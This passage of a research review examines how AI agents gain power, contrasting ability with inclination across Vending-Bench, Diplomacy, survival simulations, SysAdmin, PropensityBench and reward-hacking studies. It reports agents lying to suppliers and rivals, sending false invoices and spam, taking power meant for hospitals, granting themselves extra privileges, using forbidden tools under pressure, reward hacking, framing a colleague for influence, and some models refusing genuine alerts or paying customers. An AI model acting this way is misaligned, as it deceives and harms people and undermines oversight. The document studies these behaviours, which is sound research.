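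Agents could also get worse at tasks similar to those they had trained on. The laboratory tasks are a harder version of the household chores, with many of the same kinds of action. The model completed 18 percent of the laboratory tasks before training and 10 percent after training on household chores, compared with 13 percent after Sokoban and 14 percent after shopping. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents keep more of their other abilities if they train in environments that involve a lot of reading and long plans. Four environments are too few to establish this, but the researchers tested part of it by adding irrelevant text to the shopping pages. An agent trained on these cluttered pages completed 26 percent of the household chores, compared with 17 percent for one trained on the ordinary pages and 22 percent for the starting model.

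### XLand and its successors

In 2021, well before language models became the usual starting point, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind trained agents on a wide variety of tasks in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional environment in which software generated both the landscapes and the rules of the games. The final generation of agents played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. They could then score at least some points in every test that a human could solve, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag that they had never played. When they had no ready solution, they often experimented until something worked.

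In 2023 DeepMind extended this work with AdA, short for Adaptive Agent. AdA had a memory that lasted over several attempts at the same task, and its training rewarded it for improving from one attempt to the next. When given a new problem in an expanded version of XLand, it tried things out, remembered the results and adapted within a few minutes, about as quickly as people did. This is close to what a general skill at acquiring power would require. But AdA could act only in XLand, where every task had the same physics, the same kind of body and rules built from the same small set of parts.

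DeepMind's later agents work in more varied worlds and rely more on language. SIMA, from 2024, learned to follow written instructions in commercial video games. Versions trained on all the games but one did nearly as well in the missing game, on average, as agents trained only on it. Its 2025 successor, SIMA 2, uses the language model Gemini, so it starts a new game already knowing a great deal. In *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, a survey of more than 2,000 publications, Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026) see the same change across the field: transfer used to depend on shared physics and now depends more on shared abstract ideas.

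### Shared structure or a general strategic skill

The SocialRL matrix allows a rough test of two explanations for transfer. One is that agents learn a general strategic skill, so practice in any negotiation should help in all the others. The other is that they learn how to handle a particular structure, so practice should help mainly in negotiations of the same type. Hua and colleagues favour the second explanation, and grouping the 30 results by type supports it.

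| Relation between training and test | Number of results | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Both about the price of one item | 2 | +0.251 |
| Both about dividing goods | 2 | +0.015 |
| Different types | 26 | −0.016 |

The first row is impressive, but the other two are less so. A gain of 0.015 is within the noise, although agents had little room to improve at dividing goods, since even training directly on CaSiNo raised its score by only 0.027. Some pairs labeled unrelated did better. Training on Job Interview raised the Calendar score by 0.072 and training on Deal or No Deal raised it by 0.069, each about 30 percent of the gain from training on Calendar directly. These negotiations may share a structure that the labels miss, but redefining "structure" after seeing the results could explain any pattern of transfer. The household and laboratory tasks also show that sensible guesses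 about similarity can be wrong.

The lack of broad gains doesn't rule out a general skill either. Training a small model on one task tends to damage its other abilities, so each result reflects both what the agent learned and what it forgot. An agent might become slightly better at strategy in general but still score lower in salary negotiations because it got worse at discussing salaries.

The best candidate for a skill that helps across settings is predicting what an opponent will do next. In a separate experiment, Hua and colleagues trained copies of the small model to imitate GPT-5.2 in four of the negotiations. Some copies also learned to write down what the opponent wanted and how it would respond to the next move. These averaged 0.546, compared with 0.500 for copies that learned only the moves. Across the trained models, those that predicted responses more accurately tended to negotiate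 better, while accuracy about what the opponent wanted made little difference. Telling the untrained model to write out these predictions lowered its average from 0.454 to 0.353, so the benefit depended on learning to make them well. All these results come from negotiations the models had practised, so they don't yet show that the skill carries over to new ones.

A better test would train agents on five negotiations and test them on the sixth, repeating this with each of the six held out in turn. The researchers would have to say beforehand which negotiations share a structure. If agents improved even on a held-out negotiation that shared its structure with none of the other five, that would be evidence for a general skill.

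### Keeping the skill but not the goal

An agent that scores low in a new setting may have kept its skill but be using it to pursue a different goal from the one its trainers intended. AI researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the end. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward throughout training, so nothing had taught the agent to prefer the coin. (Krakovna and Kramar's argument about shutdown likewise relies on goals that fit the training equally well.)

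In another of their experiments, which is closer to the subject of power, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so it made sense to collect every available one. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the agent kept collecting keys it didn't need. It had learned to treat a resource as valuable in itself. An agent trained to earn money or win allies could make the same mistake, and its skill at getting them would make the mistake more serious.

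Skill and goal therefore need separate scores. In CoinRun, one score could measure how often the agent gets past the obstacles, and another how often it goes for the coin when the coin is not at the end of the level. An agent that scores high on the first and low on the second is capable but pursuing the wrong goal, though a single score based on coins would make it look incompetent.

The SocialRL matrix has only one score per cell, so it can't show whether an agent did worse because it rejected acceptable deals or because it haggled badly. After Calendar training, the agent arranged a meeting in 74 percent of negotiations, compared with 92 percent for the Marketplace agent that the researchers used as a stand-in for one without Calendar training. The Calendar-trained agent also got the best possible time more often (38 percent against 16 percent), so refusing bad offers helped. If it kept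 that habit on Craigslist, some of its fall from 0.318 to 0.167 may have come from rejecting acceptable deals, and the rest from haggling badly. Reporting how often it reached a deal separately from the prices it got in those deals would help distinguish the two.

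## Agents running businesses, trading and surviving in long simulations

In a long simulation, unlike a short game, an agent can build on what it has gained. It can use money earned in March to buy stock in April, and a bad contract can cost it months of income. This is closer to how people and companies gain power, although most of these tests measure only money.

### A simulated year with a vending machine

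The best-known test of this kind is Vending-Bench, from the start-up Andon Labs. Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs of the original version, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong. Models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered. These failures didn't cluster around the point when a model's context window (the text it can take in at once) filled up, so a lack of memory was probably not the cause. The paper also presents the benchmark as a test of whether models can acquire capital, which an AI system would need in many scenarios where it becomes dangerous.

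The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives an agent $500, a vending machine and one simulated year. The agent searches for wholesalers, haggles with them by email, moves stock into the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on price, season, weather and the day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, honest ones can go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. The location costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year.

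In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led the ranking with an average of $15,515 over five runs, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Later that month GPT-6 Sol took second place with $14,428, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Grok 4.3 had $35 left of its original $500. Small gaps in the ranking mean little. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 finished $245 behind Opus 5, but the margin of uncertainty on each score is well over $1,000.

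Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's score. That figure is a calculation rather than a person's actual earnings.

### Adding rivals

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade and send money, but each is scored separately. According to the Japanese news digest TechFeed, agents in the July 2026 round knew that their rivals were AI systems, but didn't know which model was which because they all had human pseudonyms.

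The Arena tests whether a model that makes money alone also makes money when rivals can undercut it. The table compares average final balances. Arena balances are comparable only within a round, because the rivals differed between rounds.

| Arena round | Model | Alone | In the Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 |
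| September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| September 2026 | Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

GPT-6 Sol clearly led both the September Arena and the solo results, which Andon Labs describes as matching, but Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 swapped places between the two. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in July. In an earlier round, GPT-5.5 made more money than Opus 4.7, which has a much higher solo score. Of the five pairs of models compared here, only the two that include GPT-6 Sol finished in the same order alone and among rivals.

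Five pairs are too few to estimate a correlation, and some of the Arena gaps are tiny, such as the $164 between Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 after four games. Still, the results give no reason to assume that solo scores predict success against rivals unless one model is far ahead.

Some of the agents' tactics resembled those of monopolists. In an excerpt from Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. The plan would have given one agent lasting control over another, which is a fuller form of power than a bank balance.

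Ruthless models didn't reliably win. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces and GPT-5.6 Sol broke two. Over six games, Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. GPT-6 Astra has the highest solo score, and Andon Labs says it never lied.

Lying did sometimes bring a better deal. Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its existing one charged $1.00 for a soda, when the real price was $1.35, and the new supplier matched the false price. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models but earned less. It may have earned less because it gave up dishonest tactics, or because it was worse at business. Comparing two models can't show which explanation is right. An experimenter would have to run the same model with and without a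 rule against lying.

### Real shops and real bargains

Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same kind of business with real customers in 2025. In Project Vend, a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month and lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let customers talk it into discounts and told some of them to pay into an account that didn't exist.

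A second phase went better, but IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that the companies introduced a newer model, new instructions, more tools and extra roles at the same time. We therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from its harness.

Real customers can be much harder to deal with than simulated ones. A newspaper let one AI agent run a kiosk in its office, with another as chief executive and $1,000 to start with. The business ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and was soon ruined, according to Futurism. Reporters had systematically manipulated the agent into giving away its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Vending-Bench includes dishonest suppliers, but not a group of customers trying to bankrupt the business.

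Sales reports can also make agents seem better at running businesses than they are. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) records more than $14,000 in total sales from seven real vending machines, but that figure doesn't show whether they made a profit. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes strong early sales at a Stockholm café, while the Slashdot item describes an AI-run shop in San Francisco that was empty and losing money fast. People may visit an AI-run café once out of curiosity, so early sales are a poor measure of how well the agent runs it.

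Anthropic's marketplace experiment, Project Deal, gives a cleaner comparison between models. Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 Anthropic employees, each with a $100 budget. The agents made 186 deals worth more than $4,000. In parallel versions of the market, some employees had Claude Opus 4.5 as their agent and others had the smaller Haiku 4.5. Opus got better deals on average, but people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage.

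This agrees with the bargaining experiments in which large general models did well without special training. It also shows that differences in power competence can be hard for the people affected to see. But an agent that gets a few dollars more for a used bicycle hasn't gained a position that lets it keep getting more.

### The same models in simulation and reality

At least three models have both run a simulated vending machine and tried to make money in the real world.

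| Model | Simulated year | Real business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | An existing app for 24 hours: no new revenue |
| Grok 4.5 | $3,887 | $300 and a computer for 72 hours: no revenue |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 12th place | Five new businesses for 77 hours: 11 sales, average loss of $203 |

Three models are too few to establish a correlation, and each faced a different real-world task. A few days is also very little time to build a business, since even in the simulation an agent might spend its first few days just finding a supplier.

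In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the agent received an iPhone app with 61 users, a computer, $350 and an instruction to grow the business. It made some useful changes to the code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. After 24 hours, the app had 66 users and the agent had $250.50.

Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 each and told them to make as much money as possible, but none earned anything (*7 AI models ran real businesses*, 2026). Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses from job seekers and sent them spam. Qwen 3.8 invoiced strangers for work it hadn't done, and these invoices made up most or all of the $12,431 in false invoices that the researchers later voided. Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the 72-hour experiment.

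Both experiments suggest why success with a vending machine may not carry over to starting a new business. Simulated customers come to the machine on their own, so the agent only has to stock the right products at sensible prices, whereas a new business must first find people who want what it sells.

In December 2026, Andon Labs used *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench) to test how well AI agents run businesses. Three models each started five real businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help in running them. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all fifteen lost money.

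| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first because it spent so little. It turned away paying customers because it interpreted a 24-hour delivery rule too literally, and it calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese report, adds Andon Labs' comment that this conclusion was based more on pessimism than on data. Fable 5.2 sold permit reports to builders and same-day funeral programmes, but spent more on advertising than it earned.

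Ranking by profit therefore put the model that made the least effort first, and an agent that spent nothing would have ranked above all three. Ranking by sales would put Fable 5.2 first, but a business can always increase sales by selling at a loss. Neither ranking measures skill at acquiring resources well.

Individual results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* also vary widely. Fable 5.2's funeral business alone lost $503, about half of that model's total losses. Differences between models account for about 23 percent of the variance in losses, according to a version of the earlier variance calculation. But gaps at least this large would appear about one time in eight even if the three models did not really differ.

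Fable 5.2 seems to have behaved quite differently in the simulation. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that it recognised Vending-Bench 2 and remembered details from the paper about how customers respond to prices. It suspected, often correctly, that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were part of the test. It placed small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and haggled weakly. In the real businesses, it was the only model to sell steadily.

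A model that believes it is being tested could therefore score lower without being less skilled. The two tasks also differ in many other ways, so this is only one possible explanation. Researchers could check it by running the same simulation with new names and prices, as others did with the disguised version of the Ace Attorney game.

### Alliances and betrayal in Diplomacy

Success in the board game Diplomacy depends on allies, which a vending business rarely needs. Seven players each control one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War. The board has 34 supply centres, each supporting one army or fleet. Every country starts with three centres, except Russia, which starts with four, and a player who reaches 18 wins outright. Players negotiate in private, then reveal their orders at the same time. They need allies because an army usually can't dislodge another of equal strength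 without help, but their promises aren't binding.

Meta's system Cicero showed in 2022 that an AI could play the board game Diplomacy well against people. In 40 anonymous online games, it averaged more than twice the human players' score and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. But Cicero combined a language model with a separate program for planning moves, so its success doesn't show what a language model can do alone.

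In 2025 the media company Every had general language models play against each other with full negotiation. OpenAI's o3 was the most successful, largely because it deceived its opponents, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only other model to win. In one game, Gemini was close to winning when o3 organised a coalition against it. Claude Opus 4 abandoned its alliance with Gemini after being promised a four-way draw, which the rules didn't allow. o3 then betrayed Claude, eliminated it and won the game.

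The card and board game tournaments left out this kind of contest. In this game, o3 gained power by changing what other players wanted to do, and it had to judge who would believe which promise. It had also done best in the video games of *LMGAME-BENCH*. That is consistent with a general strategic ability, but o3 was among the strongest models of its time at most things.

The number of games was small, and results in Diplomacy vary a lot. Alexander Duffy and colleagues later built a harness that lets even a fairly small language model play full games without special training. They found that larger models did best, which again fits the idea that general capability matters more than a separate talent for politics.

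### Scoring power in stories, and choosing how to survive

MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark from 2023, was an early attempt to measure power directly. Alexander Pan and colleagues took 134 text adventure games in which a player picks one of several actions in each scene, and used a language model to label changes in economic, physical and social power, as well as harms such as deception. They could then add up the power an agent gained during a story and compare the total with that of an agent that chose at random.

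The researchers found some tension between scoring well in the games and behaving ethically. But the agent only chose from options written by a human author. It could gain power because it understood the story's politics, or because the author had made the most ruthless option lead to power.

No single benchmark has replaced MACHIAVELLI, which tried to measure several kinds of power on comparable scales across many stories. Researchers have largely moved to settings where agents use tools or write their own messages, such as Vending-Bench, the simulated computer system in Azarm's *SysAdmin*, and Diplomacy. These settings allow more realistic plans, but each measures something narrower: money, excess permissions and supply centres, respectively.

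*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) describes a simulation that mostly measures agents' choices rather than their skill at obtaining resources. Four copies of the same model must survive 13 turns. Each uses one unit of power per turn and needs 12.5 units in all. In the hardest version, each starts with 10 units and a shared battery holds another 10, so all four survive if each draws 2.5. An agent can also give power to another agent, or take 10 units at a time from a forbidden grid that supplies hospitals and homes.

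The table shows five of the eleven models in the hardest version, with averages over ten runs.

| Model | Uses of the forbidden grid per run | Agents that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.1 | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.4 | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.4 | 92.5% |
| o4-mini | 34.2 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.0 | 100% |

Across all eleven models, the rank correlation between use of the grid and survival is .97. Taking power from the grid required no more skill than walking to it, so survival depended almost entirely on whether agents were willing to harm people. Need did not explain all of the theft. In the easiest version, agents started with 30 units, more than twice what they needed, but the four copies of o4-mini still used the grid about 27 times per run.

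The results for the law-abiding agents are slightly more informative about skill. The published figures imply that the copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku emptied the shared battery, which held enough for everyone. Yet more than half of them died, so they must have divided the power unevenly or too late. Agents almost never transferred power to one another, although they could talk throughout. An agent that could persuade the three others to take equal shares would have saved the whole group without drawing power from the grid.

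### Do the same models succeed everywhere?

The rankings from these settings share too few models to estimate a general correlation. None of the eleven models in the survival simulation is in Vending-Bench 2's September top ten, and the Diplomacy results come from an earlier generation of models.

For a few models, results with the vending machine did match results in the short-game tournaments. GPT-6 Astra came first in the invented betting games and in Vending-Bench 2. GPT-5.6 Sol finished well ahead of its sibling model Terra in the Eurogames, and also made more with the vending machine ($9,619 against $7,343). But Claude Fable 5.1, which came first in the invented board game and third in the invented market, made only $5,422 with the vending machine, less than half of what Opus 5 made.

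Release dates complicate these comparisons, as they did with the benchmarks, because newer models have generally earned more. Andon Labs fitted a line through the record-setting scores and found that the record rose by about $822 a month. The line fits closely partly because records can only go up. The trend also has exceptions, since Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5 and Fable 5.2 placed only 12th.

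### Persistence over long tasks

Models may succeed in these simulations mainly because they can keep working sensibly for a long time. According to a conference page from AI Engineer (2026), Vending-Bench 2 takes about 2,000 turns per run, compared with 175 or fewer for the other benchmarks listed there. Over that many turns, small differences in reliability have large effects. An agent with a 0.1 percent chance of making a ruinous mistake on each turn would have only a 14 percent chance of getting through 2,000 turns without one. If the risk per turn were 0.01 percent, that chance would rise to 82 percent.

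The failures of early models fit this explanation well. An agent that forgets an order or argues with an imaginary enemy for months will lose money however well it negotiates. The real agents that were inactive for most of their 72 hours had a similar problem. Andon Labs also says that the best models on Vending-Bench 2 keep using their tools at a steady rate all year. But persistence, like the ability to follow a long rulebook, isn't specific to power. It would help just as much with translating an encyclopedia.

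Persistence explains less about the differences between the strongest models. Andon Labs says the top performers also get good prices from suppliers, by negotiating or looking elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra earned more than twice as much as the tenth-placed model but still fell far short of the estimated $63,000. Fable 5.2's small orders and weak haggling would have cost it money however steadily it worked.

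The solo and Arena tests both last a simulated year and use much the same tools, so they should demand similar persistence. If results depended almost entirely on persistence, models should finish in roughly the same order in both. But Opus 5 made more than GPT-5.6 Sol when working alone and slightly less when competing against rivals. This reversal might reflect skill at dealing with competitors, although the Arena gap of about $400 could also be luck.

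A control task could separate persistence and other general abilities from a skill more specific to dealing with rivals. Researchers could give each model a year of simulated bookkeeping, with as many turns as Vending-Bench but nobody to bargain with or outmanoeuvre. If bookkeeping scores predicted success in the Arena and in Diplomacy about as well as success in one of those games predicted success in the other, general abilities would be enough to explain the pattern. If Arena winners also tended to win at Diplomacy when compared with models that had similar bookkeeping scores, that would be evidence for the more specific skill.

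## What current AI safety evaluations measure: ability or inclination

Researchers told the agents to make money in Vending-Bench and to win in Diplomacy, so the scores mainly reflect ability. Many safety tests, including SysAdmin, instead count how often agents take more than an ordinary job requires, which mainly reflects inclination.

An AI system gains power on its own initiative only if it tries and succeeds:

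P(gains power) = P(tries) × P(succeeds if it tries)

Suppose model A tries to gain power on 1 percent of its jobs and succeeds in half of those attempts, while model B tries on half of its jobs and succeeds in 1 percent of its attempts. Both gain power on 0.5 percent of jobs, but a test of inclination would flag only B and a test of ability would flag only A. A successor to B with A's skill and B's inclination would gain power on 25 percent of jobs. A low inclination score also gives little assurance if a user can simply ask model A to take something over.

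A model can look well behaved because it failed to notice an opportunity to misbehave, or look weak because it deliberately did badly. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists deliberate underperformance, called sandbagging, among the risks that need more research.

### Ordinary jobs with spare permissions

In SysAdmin, published in July 2026, Azarm had each model work through ten tasks on a Linux computer in a single conversation, with up to 25 turns per task. One task was to create an account that can only read log files. A model that also gave itself unrestricted administrator rights would count as seeking power.

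Seven models did each of ten tasks ten times in each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 runs. Depending on the condition, the instructions included a threat to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70 percent of the tests, a warning that reviewers would look for shortcuts, both, or neither.

Another language model, acting as judge, flagged 51 tasks, or 1.8 percent. Human reviewers rejected 11 of those, which left 40. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a corrected rate of 5.56 percent, which implies about 22 of the 40 cases. No other model exceeded 1.6 percent. Some of Gemini's cases look more like confusion than ambition, because it could see the names of later tasks and sometimes started on them without waiting for instructions.

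The threat of termination didn't increase power-seeking. The judge flagged 1 percent of tasks with the threat alone and 2 percent with neither addition. With so few cases, this difference could easily be chance.

The totals also depend on which behaviors are counted. Azarm defines power-seeking to include resisting termination, but scored refusals to abandon a task separately, as resistance to changes of goal. Claude Opus 4.6 had a corrected rate of only 1 percent, but it rejected 60 to 70 percent of genuine security alerts that told it to abandon a task, because it treated them as attempts to trick it. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 percent of runs.

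Grok 4 Fast had the lowest rate of power-seeking, at zero. It also completed the fewest tasks, between 31 and 43 percent depending on the condition, and usually gave up on a hard task after four or five turns. Across models, power-seeking was more common in tasks that took 16 to 20 turns (8.7 percent) than in those that took five or fewer (1.0 percent). A more persistent version of Grok might therefore seek power more often, even if nothing else about it changed.

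### What the control condition validates

A judge that flags no runs is useful only if it would flag bad behavior when it occurred. Azarm tested this by running Gemini 2.5 Pro 40 times with explicit instructions to acquire extra privileges, go beyond its assigned tasks and carry on despite signals to stop. The judge flagged all 40 runs, and human reviewers agreed. If the judge missed more than about 7 percent of cases like these, it would be unlikely to flag all 40.

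The control validates the judge for blatant power-seeking. Subtle cases are harder to detect, and the reviewers checked only a sample of the tasks the judge had passed. They agreed with every judgment in that sample and assumed the others were right too. If the judge had missed power-seeking in 1 percent of the 2,749 tasks it passed, the true total would have been 67 cases instead of 40. The judge and the model it assessed in the control were both Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the control tested how well a model recognises power-seeking by another copy of itself.

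In the control condition, the judge looked for attempts to gain control of the machine, not for competence. A clumsy command that achieved nothing could therefore count as much as one that secured lasting control. The condition also tested only one of the seven models. To measure ability, researchers would have to give all seven the same instruction to gain control and then score how much each one gained.

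### A forbidden shortcut that always works

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) made misbehaviour as easy as possible, so that skill would hardly matter. An agent had a job and two tools that could supposedly finish it. The safe tool required some preparation and always returned an error. The forbidden tool worked at once and needed no input, but the instructions included a description of the harm it would do.

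The benchmark has 979 scenarios, each run with six kinds of pressure, making 5,874 tests. The scenarios cover biological risks, chemical risks, cybersecurity and "self-proliferation", which includes an agent copying itself, acquiring resources and dominating other agents. If the agent resists, it receives up to 12 messages of increasing urgency from increasingly senior people. In some messages they warn of missed deadlines or financial losses, and in others they offer the agent more influence and authority.

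The table shows the percentage of tests in which an agent used the forbidden tool at any point, for five of the twelve models.

| Model | No pressure | Full pressure | Full pressure, harmless tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
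| Average of all twelve | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash looked equally safe without pressure, but under full pressure Gemini used the forbidden tool six times as often as Claude. A test of inclination without pressure can therefore be a poor predictor of inclination under pressure, and an even worse predictor of ability.

The last column shows the results when the researchers gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name, such as "enable_direct_log_access_mode" instead of "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access". The warning about its consequences stayed the same, but o4-mini used the renamed tools almost four times as often. When the researchers asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tools, the models correctly answered "no" in more than 99 percent of cases.

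Pressure may not explain the whole increase, because each new message also gave the agent up to 12 more turns in which to give in. An agent with a constant 5 percent chance of giving in at each of the 13 stages would do so in 49 percent of tests, even if the messages had no effect. But GPT-4o and Qwen 3 8B made more than 90 percent of their forbidden calls immediately after a pressure message, so the messages probably mattered. Comparing them with neutral reminders would show how much they mattered.

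Sehwag and colleagues conclude that inclination has little to do with general capability, because its correlation with scores on the LMArena leaderboard was only about .10. (They are inconsistent about whether the correlation is positive or negative.) This is weak evidence, since with twelve models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −.5 to .6.

The same models tended to misbehave in all four domains. Under full pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro used the forbidden tool in 65.5 percent of biological tests and 90.5 percent of self-proliferation tests, while o3 used it in 6.7 to 14.7 percent of tests, depending on the domain. Differences between models account for about 85 percent of the variance in the published domain scores, by the same calculation as in the table of three people in three settings. Chance has little effect on this figure because each score averages more than a thousand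 tests.

That is weaker evidence for a general inclination than it appears, because the four domains differ mainly in their stories. In every test, the approved tool keeps failing and a forbidden one is available. The benchmark may therefore measure a single habit across all four domains, much as the parts of the in-basket test all measured the same kind of desk work.

### Does inclination spread?

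Training experiments can test more directly whether an inclination learned in one setting appears in another. Most start with reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its trainers score a task. For instance, a model might write a program that quits before any tests run, so that the testing software records a pass.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so the model could usually earn the reward only by cheating. By the end of training, it cheated almost every time. They then measured its misconduct in unrelated situations. In one, the model works as a trading assistant and learns that the firm will expand its AI trading programme if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, so it can gain influence by framing a colleague.

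The table gives averages of this test and eight ratings from automated audits, on a scale from 0 to 1. It leaves out a blackmail test that critics consider unrealistic.

| Starting model | Before learning to cheat | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| Llama trained on documents that presented cheating as acceptable | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

The documents were supposed to stop misconduct from spreading, on the theory that a model that saw cheating as acceptable would not learn to misbehave in general. Instead, misconduct increased about four times as much. Only part of that increase came from learning to cheat, which probably added about 0.10, since the same model scored 0.334 after similar training on problems where cheating was impossible. Unlike the documents, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case largely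 prevented the spread.

Most of the nine measures concern deception or helping people do harm, so the averages are only indirect evidence about power-seeking. The UK AI Security Institute's replication of earlier Anthropic work, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, is more informative because it reports the colleague test separately. Golechha, Black and Bloom first trained Olmo models on documents about reward hacking, then gave them programming tasks they could cheat on. In the four runs, the models framed the colleague 65, 39, 25 and 15 percent of the time. On the other three tests, their misconduct rates never exceeded 15 percent.

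Golechha and colleagues found that this test accounted for most of the increase in misconduct. They compared the models with others that had the same training but no chance to cheat. For the smaller Olmo model, which produced the 65 and 39 percent figures, the comparison model also drifted towards misconduct, so cheating may not explain the whole increase. Two runs of the same model also differed by 26 points, so a single training run can be unreliable.

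Other researchers found almost no spread from cheating on tasks to wider misconduct. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a wider range of programming tasks, without first teaching them about reward hacking. Cheating carried over to some new tasks, including a chess game and a test in which a model could take more processors than it was allowed. But scores on the wider misconduct tests stayed near zero, except that Kimi sometimes failed one that it had also failed before training. Results on the MACHIAVELLI stories, which score power directly, were noisy and showed no sign of a change.

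*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a similar result for GPT-4o, which scored 0 percent on the main misconduct test after learning to cheat. But an internal feature that the researchers associate with a "toxic persona" became more active, so the training may have had effects that the test was not sensitive enough to detect.

Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that their models learned a collection of tricks rather than a general drive to cheat. In unfamiliar tasks, the models often tried the first trick they thought of and then stopped, even when a better one was available. They might have been only weakly inclined to cheat, or they might have been bad at finding opportunities, and we can't tell which from a count of successful cheats.

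An inclination to cheat at programming can therefore spread to framing a colleague for influence, but whether it does seems to depend on the model and on what it learned beforehand. None of these experiments shows that skill at gaining power also spreads, because framing a colleague in a simulation takes little more than a false accusation.

### How official frameworks divide the abilities

AI companies and governments have written their own lists of dangerous abilities to test for. They mostly group these abilities by the harm that could result, so the ones that would help a system gain power fall into different categories.

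Persuasion is the clearest example. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* treats harmful manipulation as a form of misuse, alongside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. In 2025, OpenAI decided to handle persuasion outside its own framework, partly by restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying.

OpenAI tracks cyber skill, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI is still researching a separate group of risks, which includes long-range autonomy and autonomous replication, the ability of a system to copy itself and keep the copies running.

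None of these lists has a separate category for earning money, but RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, includes it as part of autonomous replication. RepliBench divides replication into obtaining resources, stealing a copy of the model, installing it on new computers and keeping it running there. Of the official tests described here, RepliBench comes closest to treating several ways of gaining power as parts of one ability, but it covers only what a system needs to spread.

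Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, automated research and misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. The threshold for misaligned AI covers systems with enough access, autonomy and capacity for "subterfuge" to carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely. The policy distinguishes ability from inclination. A developer can argue that its models cannot carry out such sabotage unnoticed, or that they have no propensity to deceive and manipulate, and will probably need to combine arguments as the risk grows.

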